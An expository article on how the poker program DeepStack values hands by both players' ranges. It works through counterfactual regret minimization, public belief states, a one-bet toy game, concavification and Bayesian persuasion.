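# Belief-conditioned value functions in poker: how DeepStack valued hands by what each player could believe

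## Hidden cards and why a poker position has no single value

DeepStack is a computer program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker where each player holds two cards that the other cannot see. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's design and reports that it beat professional players. A chess program can estimate how good a position is from the position alone, but DeepStack's neural network also needs a probability distribution over each player's hidden cards. It then returns an estimated value for every hand that either player might hold. These estimates change with what each player could believe about the other, so they seem to measure the value of changing an opponent's beliefs. How far they do so depends on what "belief" means in the mathematics, which depends on the rules of the game.

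### The rules

A game, meaning a single deal, starts with two forced bets. The dealer pays the small blind, and the opponent pays the big blind, which is twice as much. Each player receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three public cards then come face up (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. On each turn, a player can fold, which gives up the pot; call, which matches the opponent's last bet; or raise, which matches it and adds more. When there is no bet to match, calling is called checking and raising is called betting. If nobody has folded by the end, both players show their cards, and the stronger five-card hand wins the pot. "No-limit" means that a bet can be any whole number of chips above a minimum, up to all the player has left. In the version researchers use, the big blind is 100 chips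 and both players start every game with 20,000.

Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game, written mbb/g. A player who always folds loses an average of 750 mbb/g, because the two players take turns as dealer and the loss alternates between a whole big blind and half of one. Professionals generally aim for winnings of 50 mbb/g or more.

### Ranges, equilibrium and exploitability

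The public state is everything both players can see, namely the face-up cards and the bets so far. A public state plus one player's own two cards makes a decision point, which game theorists call an information set. A strategy gives a probability for each legal action at every decision point.

Anyone who knows a player's strategy can infer from the player's actions which cards they are likely to hold. Suppose a player is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and always bets the strong hand but bets the weak one only a third of the time. If the player bets, the probability that they have the strong hand is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or three quarters, by Bayes' rule. A player's range is the resulting distribution over all the hands they may hold at a public state. The range depends only on the strategy and the cards, so an opponent who misjudges how often the player bluffs will have a different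 belief about the player's hand, but the range itself won't change.

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game: whatever one player wins, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the first player the same expected payoff, the value of the game, which can be written $v$. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can expect at least that payoff against any opponent. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee:

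$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_1) = v - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2),$$

where $u_1$ is the first player's expected payoff and the minimum runs over everything the opponent could do. A low figure is a promise about the worst case and says little about how much a strategy will win. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where an equilibrium player who meets someone who almost always plays rock can expect only to tie. The opponent is enormously exploitable, and the equilibrium player collects nothing for it.

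### What a bet reveals

John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, thought bluffing was central to the subject. Moravčík and colleagues quote his description of real life as a matter of asking "what is the other man going to think I mean to do".

The earlier example of the bettor shows why that question is hard to answer. Suppose the opponent holds a middling hand, which beats the weak hand and loses to the strong one. If the opponent folds to every bet, the bettor should bet with every weak hand. The opponent then learns nothing from a bet, the probability of a strong hand is back to one half, and the opponent should start calling. Bluffing is then no longer profitable, but if the bettor stops bluffing altogether, a bet always means a strong hand, and the opponent should fold again. Each player's best strategy therefore depends on the other's. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which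 neither player can gain by changing only their own.

This circular dependence also extends to play that has not happened yet. How often the bettor should have bluffed on the flop depends on what both players would do on the river, and sensible play on the river depends on the ranges that the flop betting produced. Moravčík and colleagues give this as the reason a player cannot easily reason about one poker situation in isolation.

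### Counterfactual regret minimization

The standard way to find an equilibrium in such a game is to let two strategies adapt to each other repeatedly. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which does this with a simple rule called regret matching. The rule comes from *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), by the economists Hart and Mas-Colell.

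*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the rule with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. A player shows rock and loses to paper. Rock lost a dollar, paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the player's regrets for not having played rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player then chooses at random in proportion to these regrets, with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player shows scissors next and the opponent shows rock, that round's regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The running totals become 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

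CFR keeps a set of totals like this at every decision point of the game. Write $R^{T}(I,a)$ for the accumulated regret about action $a$ at decision point $I$ after $T$ iterations, and let a plus sign mean that negative totals count as zero. The strategy for the next iteration is

$$\sigma^{T+1}(I,a) = \frac{R^{T,+}(I,a)}{\sum_{b} R^{T,+}(I,b)},$$

and if no total is positive, all actions are equally likely.

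At the start of each CFR iteration, each player has a current strategy for the whole game. At each decision point, the algorithm calculates each action's average payoff if both players follow their current strategies from there on. It subtracts the average payoff of the current mixture of actions to get the regret for that action. (Neller and Lanctot's player instead subtracts the payoff of the single action that came up.) The algorithm then multiplies the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions would lead to this point if the player always chose the actions that lead there. It adds the result to the totals, applies the formula, and includes the strategy it has just used in a running average.

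The word "counterfactual" refers to that "if". The weight leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the point, so the algorithm keeps learning about lines of play that the player's current strategy never enters. A hand's counterfactual value is the payoff a player can expect if they reach the public state with that hand. Papers on CFR usually multiply this value by the weight, which changes its scale but not how the actions compare.

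The strategies from single iterations vary widely, but their average settles down. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that each player's average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so four times as many iterations halve the bound. They also proved that once both regrets are below $\varepsilon$, the average strategies form an equilibrium to within $2\varepsilon$. A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero after every update, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, so an action that did badly early on can return without first offsetting a negative total. CFR is still in use, and *GPU-CFR* (2026) presents a version for graphics processors that runs 80 times faster.

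### Why search with fixed values fails

CFR in this form has to follow every line of play to the end of the game. Chess programs avoid this by looking only a few moves ahead, estimating the value of each resulting position instead of playing it out, and choosing the move that leads to the best one. This is sound in games without hidden information, because the values of positions under equilibrium play are enough to reconstruct equilibrium play.

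*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a very small game to show that hidden information breaks the method. The game is rock-paper-scissors, except that if either player shows scissors, the winner gets two points and the loser loses two. The first player chooses in secret, then the second player chooses. The table gives the first player's score.

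| First player's choice | Second plays rock | Second plays paper | Second plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In equilibrium both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Each of the first player's choices has an expected score of zero against that mixture.

If the first player searches one move deep, as a chess program might, and puts the equilibrium value at the end of each branch, all three values are zero. Every mixture of the three choices then looks equally good, so the search cannot identify the equilibrium mixture of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Regret matching doesn't help, because three equal values make every regret zero and the strategy stays at one third each. An opponent who answers that strategy with rock wins a third of a point per game on average.

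The zeros are correct as far as they go. They are the values of the three choices against a second player who keeps to the equilibrium mixture whatever the first player does, and against such a player any strategy at all would score zero. A real second player can adapt. Let the first player choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. The expected score is $p - 2s$ if the second player answers with rock, $2s - r$ against paper and $2r - 2p$ against scissors. The second player picks whichever is lowest, so the position after the hidden choice is worth

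$$V(r,p,s) = \min(p - 2s,\; 2s - r,\; 2r - 2p)$$

to the first player. For equal thirds this comes to −1/3, for constant rock −1, and for 40, 40 and 20 it is 0. No other mixture reaches 0, since that would require $p \ge 2s$, $2s \ge r$ and $r \ge p$ all at once, which is possible only when $r = p = 2s$. A search that used this function in place of the three zeros would find the equilibrium.

Once the values of the separate choices depend on the mixture, they also show how to improve it. If the first player plays each choice a third of the time, the second player's best answer is rock. Against rock, the first player's rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2. These values correctly indicate that the first player should play scissors less often. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point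 that in a game with hidden information, the value of an action may depend on how likely the player is to choose it.

In poker, the range takes the place of the mixture $(r, p, s)$. When a player makes a large bet with a pair of aces, the hand has no fixed value, even if the cards, the pot and the bet stay the same. If the player would make that bet only with aces, a competent opponent folds and the player wins only what is already in the pot. If the player would also make it with many weak hands, the opponent has to call some of the time, and the player earns more with the aces. Because both players have hidden cards, the value of a position depends on both ranges. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, add that with several players the values depend on beliefs about other players' beliefs, and so on.

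Game theorists avoid having to list every layer of that regress by assuming that both strategies are common knowledge: each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain the effect with an imaginary referee. Each player gets one card from a deck of 52, but only the referee looks at the cards. On each turn the player announces, for every possible card, the probability of folding, calling or raising with it, and the referee draws an action using the player's real card. Both players hear the announcement, so both can update the probabilities for both cards by Bayes' rule. Neither player knows anything that the other does not. The position consists of the public events plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and on each turn a player announces 156 numbers, three for each card.

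As long as the players' strategies are common knowledge, this game is strategically identical to the ordinary one. A public state has no single value without both players' ranges. The state and the ranges together form a public belief state, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues show that in a two-player zero-sum game each public belief state has a single value, which is the expected payoff when both players play an equilibrium from there.

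This assumption limits the kinds of manipulation the game can include. In the referee's game, a player can change the other's beliefs only by announcing a different strategy, which the other player hears. A bluff can leave the opponent unsure about the cards, but the opponent always knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs. Players at a real table don't announce their strategies, so they guess at each other's habits and can be badly wrong. The "belief" in a public belief state does not represent such mistakes.

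### Solving a coarser game in advance

For most of the two decades before DeepStack, poker researchers calculated through to the end of the game to avoid having to value a position in the middle. They solved a smaller game to make this computation feasible.

The full game is far too large for CFR to solve. In *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, Johanson (2013) counted about 6.4 × 10^161 decision points in the version with 20,000 chips. CFR stores two numbers for every action at every decision point, which would take about 10^138 yottabytes of memory even after merging hands that differ only in a swap of suits (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). The game is this large because players can choose their bet sizes. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, Johanson counted 3.2 × 10^14 decision points, which would require 523 terabytes. The program Cepheus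 essentially solved that game in 2015.

Both the cards and the bets can be coarsened. In limit hold'em, Zinkevich and colleagues coarsened the cards by sorting hands in each round into ten buckets, using a measure of their chance of winning. Their program treated all hands with the same sequence of buckets alike, which left 57 million decision points. Two billion iterations of CFR, which took four processors less than 14 days, produced a strategy with very low exploitability inside the coarse game. Zinkevich and colleagues warn that an opponent who plays outside the coarse game might still exploit it.

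No-limit hold'em needs coarser bets too. Johanson remarks that a player with $20,000 gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet, and could treat both as $100. By merging hands and bets in this way, programs reduced the game from about 10^160 decision points to about 10^14. When an opponent made a bet that the coarse game did not contain, programs usually rounded it to a nearby one. Brown, Sandholm and Amos give the example, from an auction, of treating a bid of $150 as a bid of $200. After such rounding, a poker program plays a strategy meant for a different pot and for the range of hands that a different bet would have produced.

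Programs of this kind remained behind expert players. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015. In a harsher test that looks for a strategy's weaknesses and exploits them, four such programs could be beaten by more than 3,000 mbb/g, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Moravčík and colleagues think the programs probably trailed experts because coarsening discards information. Their own program, DeepStack, still uses CFR, but it doesn't prepare a strategy for the whole game in advance. It calculates only a few actions ahead from the current situation, and where it stops, it needs a value for every hand under whatever pair of ranges CFR has reached.

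## Exact calculation: what a belief is worth in a game with one bet

Nobody can calculate exactly what each hand is worth under a given pair of ranges in full poker, but the calculation takes a few lines in a small enough game. The earlier example, where a bettor holds a strong or weak hand and the opponent holds a middling one, becomes such a game once it has a pot and a single bet.

The pot is 1. The bettor holds the strong hand with probability $p$ and otherwise the weak one, and both players know $p$. The opponent always holds the middling hand, so $p$ alone describes both players' ranges. The bettor can bet 1 or check. After a check, both players show their cards and the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can call or fold. The table gives the bettor's winnings from this point on, counting the pot as neither player's money until someone wins it. The opponent's winnings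 are 1 minus the bettor's.

| Bettor's hand | Check | Bet, opponent folds | Bet, opponent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Ferguson and Ferguson's *The Endgame in Poker* solves this game for any size of pot and bet, and gives an example from five-card stud. One player shows a five, six, seven and eight and has one more card face down. The other shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a hidden four or nine, which completes a straight, and loses with anything else.

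### The equilibrium

The bettor should always bet the strong hand, since checking wins 1 and betting wins at least 1. We still need to find how often the bettor should bluff with the weak hand and how often the opponent should call.

Suppose that after a bet, the opponent believes the bettor has the strong hand with probability $q$. Folding is worth 0 to the opponent. Calling loses 1 against the strong hand and wins 2 (the pot plus the bettor's bet) against the weak one, for an average of $2 - 3q$. The opponent should call if $q$ is below 2/3 and fold if it is above. At exactly 2/3, both are equally good.

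If the bettor bluffs with a fraction $\beta$ of the weak hands, Bayes' rule gives

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\beta}.$$

When $p$ is below 2/3, $q$ must be exactly 2/3 in equilibrium, so one bet in three is a bluff. If $q$ were higher, the opponent would always fold and the bettor should bluff more. If $q$ were lower, the opponent would always call and every bluff would lose 1. The bluffing rate is then $\beta = p / (2(1-p))$. When $p$ is 0.3, the bettor bluffs with 3/14 of the weak hands, or about 21%.

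The weak hand determines how often the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability $c$, a bluff wins $(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c$ on average, and checking wins 0. The bettor will mix bluffs and checks only if these are equal, so $c$ is one half. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that this calling rate doesn't depend on $p$, as long as $p$ is below the threshold.

If $p$ is above 2/3, the opponent folds to every bet even when the bettor bets every weak hand, because $q$ then equals $p$ and so is still above 2/3.

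### What each hand is worth

When $p$ is below 2/3, the strong hand wins 1 half the time and 2 half the time, so it is worth 1.5. The weak hand is worth 0. When $p$ is above 2/3, either hand wins the pot with a bet, so both are worth 1. Averaging over the bettor's range gives the value of the whole position:

$$V(p) = \min(1.5p,\; 1).$$

The strong hand is worth less when the bettor is very likely to hold it, because the opponent stops calling. As $p$ passes 2/3, the strong hand's value falls from 1.5 to 1 and the weak hand's value rises from 0 to 1. Neither change appears in the average $V(p)$, which is one reason DeepStack's network returns a value for every hand.

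At exactly $p = 2/3$, the hands' values are not unique. The bettor bets with both hands, and the opponent can call with any probability $c$ from 0 to 1/2 without giving the bettor a reason to stop betting. The strong hand is worth $1 + c$ and the weak one $1 - 2c$, so the correct pairs run from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0). Each pair averages to 1 when weighted by 2/3 and 1/3. On a graph of $V$, the strong and weak hands' values are the heights of a tangent line at $p = 1$ and $p = 0$. The graph has a corner at 2/3, so more than one line fits there. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved a general version of this relation between hand values and tangent lines for two-player zero-sum games.

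The corner matters because, in equilibrium, a bet brings the opponent's belief to exactly 2/3 whenever $p$ is below 2/3. At that belief, every response from always folding to always calling is optimal for the opponent. Always folding makes the hands worth (1, 1), and always calling makes them worth (2, −1). Only the midpoint, (1.5, 0), makes the weak hand indifferent between betting and checking. A search that stopped after the bet and used (1, 1) would bluff with every weak hand, even though (1, 1) is a correct pair of values at that belief.

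A second round of betting shows how a value function can replace part of a game. Suppose a bet and a call bring the pot to 3, and the bettor may then bet again, this time 3. The second round is the one-bet game at three times the stakes, so it is worth $3V(q)$ to the bettor. The bettor gets $3V(q) - 1$ on average if the opponent calls the first bet, and 1 if the opponent folds. These are equal when $4.5q - 1 = 1$, or $q = 4/9$. As long as $p$ is below 4/9, the bettor should bluff just often enough to bring the opponent's belief to 4/9 in the first round and 2/3 in the second. The strong hand is now worth 2.25. Ferguson and Ferguson get the same threshold and value by solving both rounds together.

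### How a bet splits a belief

When $p$ is 0.3, the bettor bets all the strong hands and 3/14 of the weak ones, so a bet comes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/14 = 0.45. A bet raises the opponent's belief from 0.3 to 2/3, and a check lowers it to 0. The two beliefs average to the original one:

$$0.45 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.55 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

This holds for any strategy that the opponent knows. The next table compares four of them, each against the opponent's best response.

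| Strategy when $p$ is 0.3 | Belief after a bet | Belief after a check | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check | no bets | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Bet only the strong hand | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bet the strong hand and 3/14 of the weak ones | 2/3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Always bet | 0.3 | no checks | −0.10 |

The bettor wins 0.30 by always checking, which tells the opponent nothing, and also wins 0.30 by revealing the hand completely. The bettor does best by revealing part of the information. A single bluff can mislead the opponent by raising their belief in a strong hand to 2/3 when the hand is weak. But the bettor does have a strong hand in two thirds of all bets, so that belief is accurate across all bets. Even over the weak hands alone, the opponent's average belief in a strong hand falls from 0.3 to 1/7, because checks lower the average by more than bluffs raise it. The bettor can choose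 how much to reveal to an opponent who knows the strategy, but cannot mislead that opponent on average.

The value function can also be derived from the strategies of a bettor who ignores the cards. Always checking is worth $p$. Always betting is worth $3p - 1$ if the opponent calls and 1 if the opponent folds, and the opponent picks the lower. The better of these two strategies is worth $p$ up to one half, then $3p - 1$ up to 2/3, and 1 from there on. Between $p = 0$ and $p = 2/3$, this curve lies below the straight line from 0 at $p = 0$ to 1 at $p = 2/3$. Replacing that part of the curve with the line gives $V(p)$ exactly. This operation, called concavification, replaces a function with the lowest concave function that is nowhere below it. A bettor who splits the belief between two points can earn the average of the values at those points, which lies on the straight line between them.

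### Repeated games and the cost of using a secret

Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed this mathematics in the 1960s in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Sorin writes in *Reviews and Comments* that game theorists cited the reports for decades, although hardly anyone could get hold of them. MIT Press published them in 1995 as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*.

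In the simplest model, one of several zero-sum games is chosen at random, and only one player learns which. The two players then play that game repeatedly, and each sees the other's moves. The informed player wants to use the information, but doing so can reveal it to the other player.

One of their examples has two equally likely games. In game A, the informed player wins 1 if they choose the top row and the opponent chooses the left column. In game B, they win 1 if they choose the bottom row and the opponent chooses the right column. All other outcomes pay 0. A player who always picks the row that can win reveals the game in the first round, and from then on the opponent picks the column that pays nothing. A player who ignores the information and tosses a coin to choose the row wins an average of 1/4 in every round.

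In other games the informed player should reveal all of the information or only part of it. *Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament*, the first of the reports, which Aumann republished in 2025, has a section on each of these three cases, and one theorem covers them all. Let $u(p)$ be the value per round if the informed player ignores the information. When the game repeats forever, its value is the concavification of $u$. If $u$ is already concave, as in the coin-tossing example, the informed player gains nothing by revealing information.

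Sorin outlines the proof. The informed player can guarantee at least this much by making one revealing move, which splits the opponent's belief, and ignoring the information afterwards. The move can produce any split that averages to the original belief. The informed player can't do better because each round's extra profit from the information is limited by how far that round moves the opponent's belief, and the belief can only move so much in total. With two possible games, the expected squares of all its changes add up to at most $p(1-p)$. Over $n$ rounds, the average extra profit per round therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

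This extra profit disappears if the informed player moves first in each round and the opponent answers. Ponssard and Zamir proved in *Zero-sum sequential games with incomplete information* that the value per round then equals the concavification for any number of rounds, including one. The one-bet game is such a game, so concavification gave its exact value.

Sorin notes that an infinitely repeated game may have no value if both players have private information, meaning that the most one player can guarantee may be less than the lowest payoff the other can hold that player to. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) found that this can happen even with only one informed player, if the payoff depends on the long run other than through the average. The informed player can still guarantee the concavification. A poker game is finite, so it always has a value.

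Ponssard's *The Solution of a Two-Person Poker Variant* (1974) was an early application of these ideas to poker. It solves a game where each player has a hidden card that is either high or low. The first player can drop out or raise, the second can drop, call or reraise, and the first can then drop or call. The value of each position is a function of two probabilities, one for each hidden card. Ponssard's general method, published as *Zero-Sum Games with “Almost” Perfect Information*, works backwards from the end of the game. Where the first player moves, it takes the highest of the next positions' values at every pair of beliefs and concavifies the result in that player's probability. Where the second player moves, it takes the lowest and convexifies the result in the second player's probability.

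In the version with a pot of 1, a raise of 1 and a reraise of 3, a raise brings the belief that the first player's card is high to 2/3, as in the one-bet game. A reraise brings the belief that the second player's card is high to 2/3 too. If the first player then drops, the belief that the first player's card is high falls to 1/2. These values hold provided that neither player is too likely to have a high card at the start.

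More than forty years before DeepStack, Ponssard was already calculating with values that depend on both players' ranges. The number of dimensions kept the method from being used for real poker. Ponssard reported that no numerical procedure could concavify a function in more than two dimensions, and did the work by hand with "visual judgments". A hold'em range has a separate probability for each of 1,326 two-card hands.

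### Persuasion and commitment

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) made the same mathematics familiar to economists. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but has to report the result honestly.

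Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfectly accurate investigation leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones. That result raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly one half, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

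The prosecutor's report splits the belief of 0.3 into 0.5 and 0, much as the bettor splits it into 2/3 and 0. After a report of guilt, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, as the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding after a bet. After a report of innocence, the judge is certain of innocence, as the opponent is certain of a weak hand after a check. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor can produce any set of beliefs that averages to the original belief, and that the best attainable result is again a concavification. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls such a noisy report "a calibrated lie", although the judge knows exactly how often it is wrong.

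The prosecutor commits to an investigation before learning the result and cannot change the report afterwards, but a poker player looks at the cards before deciding whether to bet. If the opponent folded whenever the belief was 2/3, just as the judge convicts at one half, the bettor would want to bet with every weak hand instead of only 3/14 of them. The opponent removes that incentive by calling half the time.

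How often the opponent calls doesn't change the bettor's total if the bettor bluffs with the weak hand 3/14 of the time. If the opponent always folds, the strong hand is worth 1 and the weak hand averages 3/14, for a total of 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/14 = 0.45. If the opponent calls half the time, the hands are worth 1.5 and 0, and the total is still 0.45. This is because the game is zero-sum and the opponent does equally well by calling or folding.

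More generally, a player in a two-player zero-sum game loses nothing by announcing an equilibrium strategy in advance. Sorin explains that Aumann and Maschler's proof uses this fact to assume that the opponent knows the informed player's strategy. Kamenica and Gentzkow also see an implicit commitment in Aumann and Maschler's use of equilibrium, and give it as one reason the two problems have the same mathematics. A public belief state likewise assumes that both strategies are common knowledge.

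Outside zero-sum games, a player who can't commit to a strategy may achieve less than one who can. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their prosecutor, who can commit, does at least as well as any sender who can't. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a long interaction can have a similar effect to commitment, because each side learns the other's strategy.

A bet also differs from an investigation because it puts money at risk. If the bettor could announce "I have the strong hand" for free, a player with the weak hand would say the same, and the opponent would have no reason to listen. According to Garrido-Merchán, free messages convey less as the two sides' interests diverge, and can convey nothing at all, but costly messages can still be informative if the cost depends on what the sender knows. A bet meets this condition because, when the opponent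 calls, it loses 1 with the weak hand and wins an extra 1 with the strong one.

### When the opponent's belief is wrong

So far both players have known $p$ and the bluffing rate. Ferguson and Ferguson write that it would be "truly remarkable" if real players agreed even on $p$, which depends on everything that happened in the earlier rounds. A player may also unknowingly give away information through a nervous gesture.

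Suppose the true probability that the bettor is strong is 0.3, but the opponent believes it is 0.9 and plays the equilibrium strategy for 0.9, which is to fold to every bet. The bettor can then bet every hand and win 1 per game instead of 0.45.

If the opponent instead believes the figure is 0.1, they still call half the time, because that is the equilibrium strategy for 0.1 as well as for 0.3. The strong hand is still worth 1.5 and the weak one 0, so the bettor still wins 0.45 on average. A mistaken belief helps the bettor only if it is high enough to change what the opponent does.

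| Opponent's belief about $p$ | Value function at that belief | Most the bettor can win when $p$ is really 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third columns differ because $V$ assumes that the belief is true. $V(0.6)$ is 0.9, which is 0.45 more than $V(0.3)$, because a bettor who has the strong hand 60% of the time wins more than one who has it 30% of the time. If the true figure is 30%, convincing the opponent that it is 60% gains nothing, so the 0.45 difference is not the profit from changing the opponent's mind.

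The values of the separate hands are more useful here. Averaging them at the opponent's mistaken belief, weighted by the true probabilities, gives the most the bettor can win. For a belief of 0.6, this is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.45, and for 0.9 it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. This works because each hand's value is the most that hand can win against the opponent's equilibrium strategy for that belief. But the bettor has to learn the opponent's belief by some other means, and the opponent has to play the equilibrium strategy for that belief.

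These figures separate three activities that are easy to confuse: choosing a strategy, departing from it with one hand, and exploiting a false belief.

The bettor's strategy shapes the range that the opponent infers after each action. Compared with never bluffing, betting 3/14 of the weak hands lowers the opponent's belief that the bettor is strong after a bet from 1 to 2/3, and raises the bettor's winnings from 0.30 to 0.45. The opponent knows the strategy and holds accurate beliefs throughout. The value function fully accounts for this kind of influence.

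A bettor who normally follows the equilibrium strategy might once bet a weak hand when the strategy called for a check. This does not change the range, so an opponent who works it out from the strategy still arrives at 2/3, as after any other bet. The weak hand wins an average of 0, the same as if the bettor had checked. Counterfactual values measure choices like this, where the bettor changes the action for one hand and the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

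Adding up the values of individual hands therefore doesn't give the effect of a new strategy. Each weak hand wins 0 whether it bets or checks, but if the bettor bets all of them, an opponent who learns of this will lower the belief after a bet to 0.3 and call every time. The bettor's average winnings then fall from 0.45 to −0.10.

To exploit a false belief, the bettor needs an opponent who is wrong about the cards or the strategy and stays wrong. If the opponent calls with probability $c$, always betting wins an average of $1 - 1.1c$ when $p$ is 0.3. This beats the equilibrium's 0.45 only if the opponent calls less than half the time. Always betting gains 0.55 over the equilibrium value if the opponent is sure to fold, and loses 0.55 relative to it if the opponent is sure to call. An opponent who folds for ten games, then realizes the mistake and always calls, wipes out the bettor's expected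 gain in ten more games.

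## How DeepStack's network represents values that depend on beliefs

In the one-bet game, a short formula gave the value of each hand. Nobody has such a formula for hold'em, so Moravčík and colleagues approximated the values with a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They calculated hand values for millions of random poker situations, then adjusted the weights until the network's outputs came close to those values.

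### Inputs and outputs

The network approximates a function of the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges. The function returns two lists of counterfactual values, with one value for every hand each player might hold:

$$f(\text{pot},\ \text{public cards},\ r_1,\ r_2) = (v_1, v_2).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ranges, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the lists of values. Each value is an estimate of what a hand would win on average if both players followed an equilibrium from that point on.

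The network receives the pot size as a fraction of the players' stacks, the chips they start the game with. It outputs values as fractions of the pot, so a value of 0.10 in a pot of 2,000 chips means an average profit of 200 chips. Scaling the values this way helps the network generalize across pot sizes. The pot size is still a necessary input because it determines how much the players have left to bet.

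The values are calculated as if the chips in the pot still belong to whoever put them in, so one player's profit is the other's loss. In the one-bet game, the pot belonged to nobody, and the two players' winnings added up to 1. If each player had put in half the pot, the bettor's 0.45 and the opponent's 0.55 would become −0.05 and 0.05.

The network doesn't take the order of the bets as an input. Two betting sequences that lead to the same pot, public cards and ranges leave the players with the same game, so the values are the same. Whatever the earlier bets revealed about the cards is already in the ranges. DeepStack uses the network only at the start of a betting round, when neither player has a bet to match, so the network doesn't need the size of such a bet as an input.

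A chess value function takes a position and returns one number. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, treats this as a special case of the poker function. If each player could hold only one hand, each range would be a single probability of 1 and each list would contain a single value. Schmid, who co-designed DeepStack, also explains why the function can take two separate ranges instead of a probability for every pair of hands, of which there are about 1.6 million before any public cards appear. Players choose their actions without seeing each other's cards, so the probability of a pair is proportional to the probability of the deal multiplied by each player's probability of having acted as they did with that hand. The rules fix the probability of the deal, which is zero for two hands that share a card, so the function needs only 1,326 probabilities for each player.

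The two ranges affect a hand's value in different ways. If the game ends with both players showing their cards, the first player's hand $h$ is worth

$$v_1(h) = \sum_{h'} U(h,h')\, r_2(h'),$$

where $U(h,h')$ is the first player's payoff when the opponent holds $h'$, and is zero for impossible pairs. Only the opponent's range appears in this sum. In the one-bet game, for example, the bettor's range makes no difference to what either hand wins once the opponent has called. A player's own range changes the value of that player's hands only through the way the opponent responds to it.

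The network also returns values for hands that have zero probability in a range, because CFR needs those values to determine whether a player would do better by staying in with a hand they currently fold.

### Whose beliefs the ranges are

DeepStack computes its own range from its strategy. It starts with every hand equally likely. After each of its actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that its strategy takes that action with that hand, then rescales the results to sum to 1. An opponent who knew the strategy would reach the same distribution, except that they would also rule out hands containing their own cards.

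The opponent's range is the belief about the opponent's hand that would follow from the opponent's actual strategy. DeepStack doesn't have access to that strategy, so when it uses the network during a game, it computes the range from a candidate strategy that CFR generates for a simulated opponent.

Neither range represents what a player actually believes. Suppose a professional is convinced that DeepStack never bluffs on the river. The network's inputs stay the same, because DeepStack's range still contains all the hands it would bluff with. Representing the professional's mistake would require a third distribution, for what the professional believes about DeepStack's hand. If DeepStack could also be wrong about that belief, representing its mistake would require a fourth.

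Such beliefs about beliefs matter in poker. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) describes a player who holds the second-strongest hand against an opponent with the third-strongest. The hand is very valuable if the player knows the opponent's hand is weaker, but a player who thinks the opponent's hand is stronger may fold and lose money. The opponent's best action depends on which the player believes.

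The network needs only two distributions because DeepStack's design assumes that both players' strategies are common knowledge. The same distribution therefore gives the first player's range, what the second player believes about the first player's hand, what the first player thinks the second player believes, and so on.

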